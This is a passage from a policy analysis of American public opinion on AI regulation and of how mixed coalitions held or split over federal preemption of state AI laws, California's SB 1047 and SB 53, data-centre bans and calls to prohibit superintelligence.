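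| Export controls on AI | 61 | 72 | 59 | 70 | 49 | 73 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55 | 49 | 48 | 62 | 44 | 61 |
| AI ban over no regulation | 73 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 64 | 74 |
| AI ban over standards | 26 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Data centre ban over no AI rules | 63 | 49 | 62 | 51 | 49 | 65 |
| Data centre ban over guardrails | 44 | 29 | 43 | 33 | 27 | 43 |

The survey included about 350 people from each party, so party gaps smaller than roughly seven to ten points, depending on the question, could easily be due to chance. The five-point gap on an off switch is therefore not evidence of a real difference. AIPI's toplines contain wider gaps than the 11-point one on export controls, which the institute's report calls the widest between the parties. Democrats were 17 points more likely to choose an AI ban over no regulation, and 14 to 15 points more likely to choose a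 data centre ban.

Party differences are therefore small when the rule is about keeping control of AI, and larger when it prohibits something. Adding guardrails reduced support for a data centre ban by about 20 points in both parties, so the gap between them was almost unchanged. In an independent poll from February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 57% of Democrats opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 38% of Republicans.

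Warnings about bias may divide the parties more than warnings about safety do. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how Americans and Germans want companies to moderate AI output, predicts that Republicans will accept moderation for safety but oppose moderation meant to reduce bias, which they might see as ideological. *How new issues become polarized* similarly suggests that competing definitions of a problem and disagreements about policy tools can help make AI a partisan issue. Its survey and case studies of state legislators found broad support from both parties early on.

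Another poll found that party had no significant effect on opinions about regulating AI after accounting for ideology, income, education and other characteristics, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Democrats and Republicans may still have answered differently, because party and ideology overlap so much that accounting for one can hide differences in the other.

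Age divided voters more than party did. Support for mandatory safety testing rose from 46% among voters under 35 to 83% among those 65 and older. Concern about AI rose less, from 41% to 73%, although the institute's report describes it as the widest demographic difference in the study. Since many people over 65 have retired, fear for their own jobs is unlikely to explain these differences.

Younger voters' answers are harder to interpret. Fewer than half supported safety testing, but 64% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation. Testing is a much milder rule than a ban, but the testing question included opponents' arguments and the ban question did not. Only 215 respondents were under 35, so the margin of error for this group is about nine points, and some may not have had a settled view.

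Women were more likely than men to choose bans over unregulated AI, whereas men were more likely to support export controls and international standards. Part of the second difference arises because about a quarter of women answered "not sure" to both questions. Men and women hardly differed in their support for an off switch or safety testing. A campaign for a pause or a data centre ban may therefore attract more women than men, while one for safety testing should appeal to both about equally.

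The evidence on income is mixed. In the seven-country study, people with higher incomes supported regulation more. But among people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these advantages, while the preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. In the 2023 American survey, people with higher incomes were more supportive of banning advanced AI but no more supportive of slowing its development.

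Views of AI also vary with experience of using it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of frequent users. Frequent users were no less negative about data centres. However, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that people who use AI at least weekly were one of the few groups to favour building them, with 54% in support.

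### Costs, China and party leaders

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which nearly eight in ten registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for government to address AI regulation. The choice of warning may still matter, because this agreement may not last once a rule costs money, affects competition with China or becomes associated with a politician.

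Most of the poll questions that mention a downside of regulation describe it as a burden on companies or slower innovation, not as a higher price or tax for the respondent. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that people were wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups were also wary of government regulation.

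Costs to households could help or hurt a campaign, depending on whether AI or the proposed policy causes them. A household that expects a data centre to raise its electricity bill has a reason to support limits on data centres, but one that expects a retraining programme to raise its taxes has a reason to oppose the programme. The popularity of a dividend paid for by AI companies suggests that people are more willing to support help for workers when someone else pays.

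Most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, though a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens commissioned that poll.

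Rivalry between countries does seem to affect the kind of rule people support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans supported export controls that would keep AI from China and other adversaries. After reading opponents' warning that China might continue without restrictions, only 49% supported shared international safety standards, and 33% opposed them. A campaigner who stresses the danger of a hostile country with advanced AI might win Republican votes for export controls while making an international agreement harder. Such an agreement is a more natural aim for people worried about extinction, because a pause in one country would not stop the others.

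A party leader's position could matter more than costs or China, since voters often follow politicians they trust on issues that divide the parties. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). But many Republican voters have not followed him. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the administration's AI plan, said Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that these voters are more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm.

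Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans viewed them more favourably and Democrats much less favourably, according to The Washington Times (2026). If trust in the companies reduces support for slowing AI development, as the 2023 survey suggests, this split could eventually divide the parties over regulation too.

Much of the support for state regulation is also conditional. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The institute counts 70% as wanting states to keep some authority, but that figure includes the 50% of voters who would let states act only until Congress passes a law. If federal safety rules came with it, many of them might accept preemption, in which a national law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subject.

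Polls that mention a president rarely show how much his name affects the answers. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main supporters of a bill to block state AI laws, and 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. No comparison group saw the question without Trump's name, so the result can't separate dislike of the bill from dislike of Trump.

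The AI Policy Institute's survey results weakly suggest that the Trump administration's involvement puts some Democrats off. When respondents read that White House officials were considering a formal safety review, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. When another question attributed a review like the one for new drugs only to "other officials", 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose it. The questions also differed in other ways, including the answer options, so the mention of the White House may not explain the difference. But 94% of Democrats in the survey disapproved of Trump, and a safety rule that becomes known as his could lose their support without gaining much among Republicans.

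## How mixed coalitions have held or split in fights over AI law

Lawmakers can test a coalition by offering some of its members a deal. In the United States, groups worried about children, artists, workers and catastrophe have fought together since 2025 to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. They have won so far, but they nearly lost in 2025 and won partly because an exemption was badly drafted. Money, powerful individuals and unexpected events also shaped these fights, so we can't tell from them what any choice of framing achieved by itself.

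### What would split a coalition

Campaigners can unite people around a shared reason or a shared rule. PauseAI's members, for example, are mostly united by a reason, fear of extinction. They may disagree about how long a pause should last, but a law that made extinction less likely would give all of them something. A union and a parents' group that both oppose preemption agree only on the rule. The union wants states to be free to limit automation and the parents want them to be free to restrict chatbots, so a legislator can satisfy one group without giving the other anything.

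A partner should accept such an offer if it expects to gain more by accepting than by fighting on. Suppose, for illustration, that the parents' group thinks it has a 60% chance of defeating a federal ban on state AI laws. If keeping all the child-safety laws it cares about is worth 100 points to the group and losing them all is worth zero, fighting on is worth 60 points on average. The ban's sponsor then offers to exempt four-fifths of those laws in return for the group's support. That offer is worth 80 points, so a group that cared only about children would accept it, leaving the union to fight on with fewer allies.

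If a lawyer warns the parents that the exemption has only a 50% chance of surviving in court, the value of the offer falls to 40 points, and the group should keep fighting.

An offer is therefore most likely to split a coalition built on a shared rule if it can exempt one partner's laws without exempting another's, and if the first partner trusts the exemption. Loyalty can also hold a coalition together, since a group that deserts its allies may have trouble finding new ones. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, because partners who want to stop a ban need to agree only on what they oppose.

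### Many reasons to oppose one moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill, then spread to union leaders, left-wing Democrats, religious conservatives and populists such as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. White House technology advisers and large companies supported the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft and Meta among the companies that made it their top priority.

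Democrats on the Senate's commerce committee collected some of the objections in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The quotations mention landlords who use algorithms to set rents, pornographic deepfakes, scams against the elderly and harm to working people. None mentions extinction or loss of control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest, warning that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years.

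The Democrats chose these quotations, so the list isn't a fair sample of what opponents thought. But safety groups also chose to talk about everyday harms. Encode AI, a youth-led group that had campaigned for a California bill against catastrophic AI risks, appears on the list with a warning about deepfakes and fraud. Three days before the Senate vote, it announced that it was leading a coalition of more than 140 groups with child-safety organisations (Encode AI, 2025). In a joint letter, Common Sense Media, Encode and others asked senators not to strip "children, creators, and Americans from all backgrounds" of basic protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that works on AI safety, helped recruit 260 state legislators and gather more than 25,000 petitions from voters.

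Bannon made the civilizational argument on his podcast. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quotes him calling the heads of AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". His audience and supporters of the child-safety groups could oppose the same provision without hearing each other's reasons.

Others could oppose the moratorium without fearing AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Many state officials wanted to keep their own authority. Money was also at stake, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had tied the moratorium to broadband grants to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. According to coverage reproduced by the Economic Security Project, campaigners warned that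 states that regulated AI could lose access to the full $42 billion broadband fund, not just the $500 million set aside for AI. A governor could therefore oppose the moratorium to protect rural internet access.

### The Blackburn and Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican opponent. She wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. The state's ELVIS Act restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. On June 27, her office told Axios that she would try to remove the moratorium from the bill (*Scoop*, 2025).

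By Sunday she had made a deal with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* adds that she agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act. The deal offered something to the two groups she cared about most, but little to workers, tenants or people worried about catastrophe.

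That evening, Arnold and Bullock, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, published an analysis of the text, *The AI Moratorium* (2025). They noted that the exemption covered a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. The more narrowly a law targeted AI, the less likely the exemption was to protect it. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably lose their protection. Companies could still challenge those laws in court, even if judges ultimately found them exempt.

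On Monday, campaigners sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. The people she had hoped to satisfy also rejected the deal. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the deal without its input. A dockworkers' union objected that states still couldn't protect workers from automation, which better-drafted exemptions for children and artists would not have changed.

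Blackburn withdrew late that night and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted against his own proposal. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" and that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

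The vote margin makes the opposition look stronger than it had been. Only four Republican senators had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate, and the compromise was gaining support until Blackburn withdrew from it. Once Cruz gave up, his colleagues had little reason to defend an unpopular provision.

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, gives safety groups much of the credit for building the coalition but doubts that concern about AI safety won the vote. Blackburn changed her mind only when she learned that the exemptions might not work. If the moratorium had covered only rules on extreme risks, he wrote, "I bet it would have passed." The invented example leads to the same prediction, since such a ban would have left the laws on children and artists alone. But no one has tested that prediction, and a legal memo, a few phone calls and the broadband fund also affected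 the outcome.

The coalition had one argument that an exemption couldn't address. Blackburn said that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary from the safety side, criticizes her for "focusing on the wrong threats" but fully accepts this reasoning. People who disagree about which AI danger matters most can still agree that someone should be free to regulate AI.

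### What later proposals offered

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican leaders were again seeking support for similar language that November, in the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* presents a letter against the plan from parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and others. UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas among the opponents. This attempt also failed, and in December Trump issued his order to sue states that regulate AI.

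Since then, supporters of preemption have offered more in return. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | State laws it would leave | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | General laws that also apply to AI | None |
| Blackburn and Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for five years | Laws on child safety and likenesses, unless they burden AI disproportionately | None |
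| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and penalties on developers for other people's crimes | General laws on children, fraud and consumers; zoning for data centres | Child-safety features, age checks and protection from higher electricity bills |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Laws on the use and deployment of AI | Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports for the largest developers |

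The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mostly addresses personal threats. Its first four headings cover children, communities, creators and free speech. In 2025, Blackburn objected that the moratorium would let technology companies exploit "kids, creators and conservatives", and the framework includes provisions for all three groups. It asks Congress to act against impersonation scams and to stop new data centres from raising household electricity bills, and it lets states decide where data centres go.

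People worried about catastrophe would get much less. Under the framework, national security agencies would learn what advanced models can do and plan for any dangers, but Congress would not create a new body to regulate AI, and states could not regulate its development. Workers would get training and research into how AI changes their jobs, but no limits on automation. Such an offer could split a coalition, because it would address many personal worries but block the state laws that safety groups most want.

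However, the framework has the same weakness as Blackburn's deal. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists child-safety laws among those that states could keep. But the framework's text refers to "generally applicable" laws protecting children, and a law written specifically for chatbots might not qualify. A parents' group that remembered the ELVIS Act would have good reason to ask for clearer wording.

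The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the White House framework, says in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) that a consensus emerged from the moratorium fight that state laws should not be preempted without a national framework to replace them. The coalition partners still have much to argue about, since each wants a national framework to cover different harms.

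### When safety groups received the better offer

The next proposal offered more to people worried about catastrophe. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with two more House members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. They would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's safety requirements.

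Charlie Bullock, one of the lawyers who had analysed Blackburn's deal, works mainly on severe risks from AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed. He points out that a federal agency could write detailed rules for auditors, for example on conflicts of interest, whereas Illinois' audit law doesn't explicitly give the state that power. Yet he thinks Congress should reject the draft unless it preempts fewer state laws.

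Safety groups also rejected the draft Great American AI Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but argued that states had done far more for child safety and consumers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) bases its case on the concerns of other coalition partners, as the title suggests. More than 130 groups signed a letter against the draft, which Demand Progress published in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The leaders of two unions gave the draft a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

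Loyalty may have kept the safety groups from breaking away, but they also had their own reasons to refuse the draft. Bullock expects AI to become more dangerous and states to pass stronger safety laws between 2027 and 2029, and the draft would block many of those laws. A safety group that accepted it would give up future victories in return for rules it already considers inadequate.

It is also hard to write a law that separates the partners' interests. A company may have to change how it trains a model to make its chatbot safe for children, and training counts as development under the draft. Bullock compares this with a Supreme Court case that struck down California's ban on selling certain pork. The ban effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law didn't allow states to do. By the same reasoning, a judge could treat a state law about children's chatbots as regulation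 of AI development, even if the law mentions only how companies offer the chatbots to the public.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override Idaho's chatbot law. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would replace California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, which artists could use to check whether companies had copied their work. Child-safety groups and artists therefore had direct reasons to oppose a bill about catastrophic risk.

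Clearer wording could split the coalition. If the draft replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk, Bullock expects that most of the safety community, and other opponents such as child-safety advocates, would support it or stay neutral. The new rules would do little about lost jobs, so the unions would still have reason to object, but they would have fewer allies. So far, the coalition may have held together as much because of drafting problems as because of goodwill.

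Events have also changed the bargaining. Trahan decided to support the bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development after that summer's hacking incidents. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still far from consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

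The two sides were still fighting in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since the previous December. House Democrats had promised their own framework by the end of the year. In 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*, Ted Lieu, who chairs the House Democratic caucus, says the Obernolte and Trahan draft had met "intense" resistance from civil rights, labour and AI safety groups. Democrats will therefore have to write a law that satisfies these groups, which have so far only needed to agree on what to block.

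### Two California safety bills

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that responded to worry about AI catastrophe, with the support of an economic justice group, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Many opponents warned that it would hold back innovation and discourage companies from sharing their models freely.

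The AI Now Institute, a research group known for its work on present-day harms, describes California's SB 1047 in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* as a narrow set of documentation and review requirements that much of the industry fought "with all their might". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could overlook dangerous uses of smaller ones.

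The artists in this coalition stayed in it after winning protections of their own. On September 17, Newsom signed two laws that protect performers from unauthorised digital copies, a priority for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A week later, more than a hundred Hollywood figures publicly urged him to sign SB 1047 as well, arguing that it would protect everyone and not just artists. No one had asked them to give up the safety bill in return for their own laws, so they faced a weaker test than Blackburn did.

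Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill on catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It dropped SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious approval, endorsed the new bill. An expert group commissioned by Newsom had also recommended more transparency, and one of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047.

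The central warning hardly changed between the two bills, so a new framing is unlikely to explain why one became law and the other didn't. The later bill placed lighter requirements on companies and had Anthropic's endorsement and expert support. These changes came together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

SB 53 shows that a warning about catastrophe can lead to a law when the law costs companies little. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar transparency rules. But Bullock notes that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a vague document, and he considers Musk's xAI an example. A coalition can pass a law by making it milder, but some partners may then wonder whether it was worth passing.

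### Did the data-centre revolt spread?

Opposition to data centres has won more elections than any other AI issue. In November 2026, voters approved bans or restrictions on them in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarising an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, defeated the governor of Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Newton writes that Musk and political groups that support the AI industry gained almost nothing from their spending.

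But these victories don't show that AI decided the national result, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Newton says voters punished Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, as well as for the administration's support for AI companies. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agree that AI was rarely the main issue in campaigns. Hinojosa and Brown ran in a very good year for their party and might have won without mentioning data centres.

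There is little sign that voters' anger about data centres has turned into demand for rules on advanced AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply during 2026, while demand for more AI regulation hardly changed. More people could object to local data centres without wanting new federal rules. Opponents whose town has banned data centres also already have what they wanted, and would gain nothing more from a federal bill on safety testing.

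Politicians have more readily connected data centres to wider concerns about AI. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres as a way to slow AI down. According to Newsroom America, Greg Casar, the leader of the progressive Democrats in Congress, described the midterm results as the first sign of a far larger upheaval over AI. Such leaders can turn the movement's support into national law even if most of its members joined because of noise or electricity bills.

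The restrictions could also unintentionally slow the development of advanced AI. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Campaigners for a pause would welcome a slowdown, but Newton points out that companies can build in other states or countries. A ban on data centres also would not make the models that companies already run any safer.

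This makes local opponents unreliable allies for safety campaigners, because many may drop their opposition if a company promises to pay for its own electricity and build somewhere else. The White House framework already offers them much of this by protecting household bills and leaving zoning to the states.

### Alliances built on a warning of catastrophe

The largest public alliance on the civilizational side formed around a very short statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack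 Obama's former national security adviser.

The signers didn't necessarily support the ban for the same reason. The statement's introduction lists several concerns about superintelligence, including that it could make human workers obsolete, take away people's freedom, threaten national security or cause extinction. The alliance was therefore more like the one against preemption than its subject suggests.

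It would be hard to split these signers with an exemption, because no clause can protect only some of them from extinction. A milder rule would threaten the alliance more. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a temporary ban fell by two-thirds when people could choose safety standards instead. A government might likewise satisfy many of the signers by offering testing instead of prohibition.

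Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), an article on a small website, describes the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which more than 40 organisations and 90 individuals signed in March. The signatories included SAG-AFTRA, a conference of Christian leaders and the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation. The declaration repeats the earlier call to prohibit superintelligence and also demands criminal accountability for AI companies. Unions are evidently willing to support a civilizational demand when it comes with others they like.

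Neither document has been tested in negotiations over a bill. A real ban would need a definition of superintelligence, an inspector and probably an agreement with China, and the signers might disagree about each. Signing also requires very little of the signers, so the breadth of the alliance is stronger evidence that people with very different politics accept the warning than that they would act together.

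In Britain, ControlAI's staff brief parliamentarians privately, then ask them to support a public statement that cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than a hundred had supported it by December 2025, including the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. That total includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so it isn't a count of votes in the House of Commons.

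ControlAI's campaign suggests that a warning can work on legislators even if it does poorly with the public. But it can't show that the warning about extinction was why parliamentarians joined. The group's staff offered each of them time, information and an easy request, and Labour had promised binding rules on powerful AI in its 2024 manifesto. A similar campaign about jobs might have recruited as many parliamentarians. It would take a vote on a costly bill to show how firmly those who joined support regulation.

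### The risk of partisan sorting

A coalition can also lose members when its cause becomes associated with one party. Climate change is the usual cautionary example. In 1997, Gallup found that just under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. That year Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican former speaker, appeared together in an advertisement asking for action, though Gingrich came to regret it. In 2009, only eight Republicans voted for the House's main climate bill, which the Senate never passed.

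Climate change became a partisan issue even though campaigners warned of danger to the whole planet, and later attempts to make the danger feel personal did not restore agreement between the parties. Industry money, a recession and Al Gore's prominence all contributed to the split, so it can't be blamed on how campaigners described the danger.

AI could follow the same path if voters come to see regulation as a Democratic attack on Trump's allies in the technology industry. Democrats won in November partly by opposing data centres, the issue on which the parties' voters already differed most. If the new Democratic governors restrict construction and Republicans defend it, a local dispute about water and electricity could become a national test of party loyalty. Safety testing might suffer from the association, even though voters in both parties support it.

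The alliances against preemption give Republican governors, state legislators and religious groups a stake in regulation. Blackburn has proposed a bill that preempts fewer state laws than the White House wants. Republican sponsors of the Great American AI Act have accepted federal audits of AI companies, which would make it harder for their party to treat oversight as a purely Democratic idea.

Much now depends on Trump, who can still veto any bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Hashim has predicted that Congress will pass rules for the most advanced AI early in 2027 and that Trump might sign them. If he does, Republican voters will have a law signed by their own party's president to defend. If he vetoes a Democratic bill, the Republicans who helped defeat the moratorium will have to choose between their party's leader and their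 former allies.
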